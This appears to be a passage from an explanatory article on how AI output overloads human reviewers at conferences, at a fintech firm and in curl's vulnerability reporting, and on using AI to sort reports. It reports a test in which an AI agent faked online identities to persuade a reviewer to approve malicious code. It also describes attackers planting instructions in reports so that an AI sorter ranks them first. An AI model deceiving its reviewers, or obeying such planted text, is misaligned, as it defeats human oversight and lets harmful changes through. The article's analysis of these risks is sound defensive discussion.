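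Neither conference has kept its submission numbers down. STOC's committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or many more without new rules. According to the committee, ICLR received 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier. But the totals might have been even higher without the limits, and an increase isn't bad in itself if AI is helping researchers solve more problems. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027.

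### Approving the work of AI agents

Companies that require a person to approve what AI agents do can create the same overload. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, who is responsible for information security at the financial technology company Infineo, says agents there can produce dozens of code changes a day, each needing human approval. He expects that reviewers will eventually approve a batch just to get through it. If perhaps 99% of an AI's output is fine, people get used to approving it and miss the change they should have questioned.

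This is a manager's judgement, and Garcia gives no count of bad changes that reviewers approved. An invented example shows why such a count is hard to get. If agents propose 60 changes a day and a careful check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes ten hours, more than a working day. If 1% of the changes are bad, a reviewer who approves everything unread is still right 99% of the time and lets a bad change through roughly every other day, and nobody could tell from the approval records. The company could find out by adding deliberately faulty changes and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

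Agents may also try to deceive a reviewer. TechTarget mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a person to approve malicious code. Garcia thinks ordinary overload is the greater danger for most organisations.

The people who overloaded reviewers at curl, STOC and Infineo wanted a reward, a publication or finished code, and none of them is known to have set out to exhaust the reviewers. The agent in the British test did act against its reviewer, but it deceived the reviewer rather than sending too many reports. A deliberate flood could do more harm than any of these cases, because the attacker could choose the timing. Someone who knew of a serious flaw in curl could send hundreds of plausible reports about other things while exploiting the flaw. An attacker could also flood the doctors who oversee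 a clinic's AI with false error reports.

### The report that a filter might hide

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new tool for checking free software. The curl security team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, according to *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026). An attack would have been very difficult and more likely to crash the program than take it over. Even so, curl rated the flaw "high", and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) counts only two others with that rating since 2021.

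The report would have waited until August if Tong had sent it in early July, and nobody would have read it if curl had filtered out reports written with AI. Such a filter would have looked perfect when Stenberg announced the instant bans, because he had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI's help. But he writes in *ignore the slop* that by October 2026, curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent (Stenberg, 2026), so the same filter would have blocked every one.

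A filter's average error rate also doesn't show which reports it drops. Losing one genuine report in 50 is tolerable if the lost ones describe trivial flaws. But a filter trained on past reports may be most likely to reject unusual ones, which may well include the report of the most serious flaw.

Reviewers can check some of the reports that the filter rejects. In the queue example, it rejects 22.6 reports an hour, of which 0.1 are genuine. The team has time to read ten of the rejected reports an hour, chosen at random, and would recover about 44% of the genuine ones. However, reviewers would have to read an average of 226 rejected reports to find a genuine one, and people stop paying attention during this sort of work, for the reasons Axelsson gave about false alarms.

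Because most curl reports are now public, other people can do this checking. The maintainers label every report with their verdict, even when they decide it isn't a vulnerability. Anyone can object, and *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers will reassess a report if the argument is convincing. A clinic couldn't publish its reports this way if they contained patients' data.

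A reporter's view of how severe a flaw is has limited use for deciding what to read first. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem, so few serious flaws should end up in public by mistake. But they often overstate, and LWN quotes the remark that every report was labelled critical in the hope of a reward. Sorting the queue by claimed severity would therefore put the junk reports first.

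### Letting AI sort the reports

Garcia deals with overload by having other agents pick out what a person should inspect. He uses a different model for the checking and doesn't tell it that another agent wrote the code. Irreversible actions still go to a person.

curl's experience gives some idea of how well AI can judge its own findings. After Tong's report, the project asked Anthropic to scan its code regularly. On 5 November 2026, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg passed them on to the other maintainers over several days to soften the impact. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

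| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner therefore found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. In the finding that was completely wrong, the scanner suggested a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

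The scanner did better at ranking its findings. It rated one medium and the other 44 low. The maintainers confirmed the medium one, though they downgraded it to low, and only four of the others. One email is too small a sample to prove much, but the result suggests using AI to decide which findings people read first and letting them decide which ones are valid.

Attackers can also manipulate an AI sorter. They can test their reports on a similar model until one gets a high score, or include text that instructs the sorter to rank the report first. If the sorter only sets the order of review, a successful trick wastes a reviewer's time and delays other reports. If it can also reject reports, any genuine report it rejects by mistake is lost unless someone checks the rejects.
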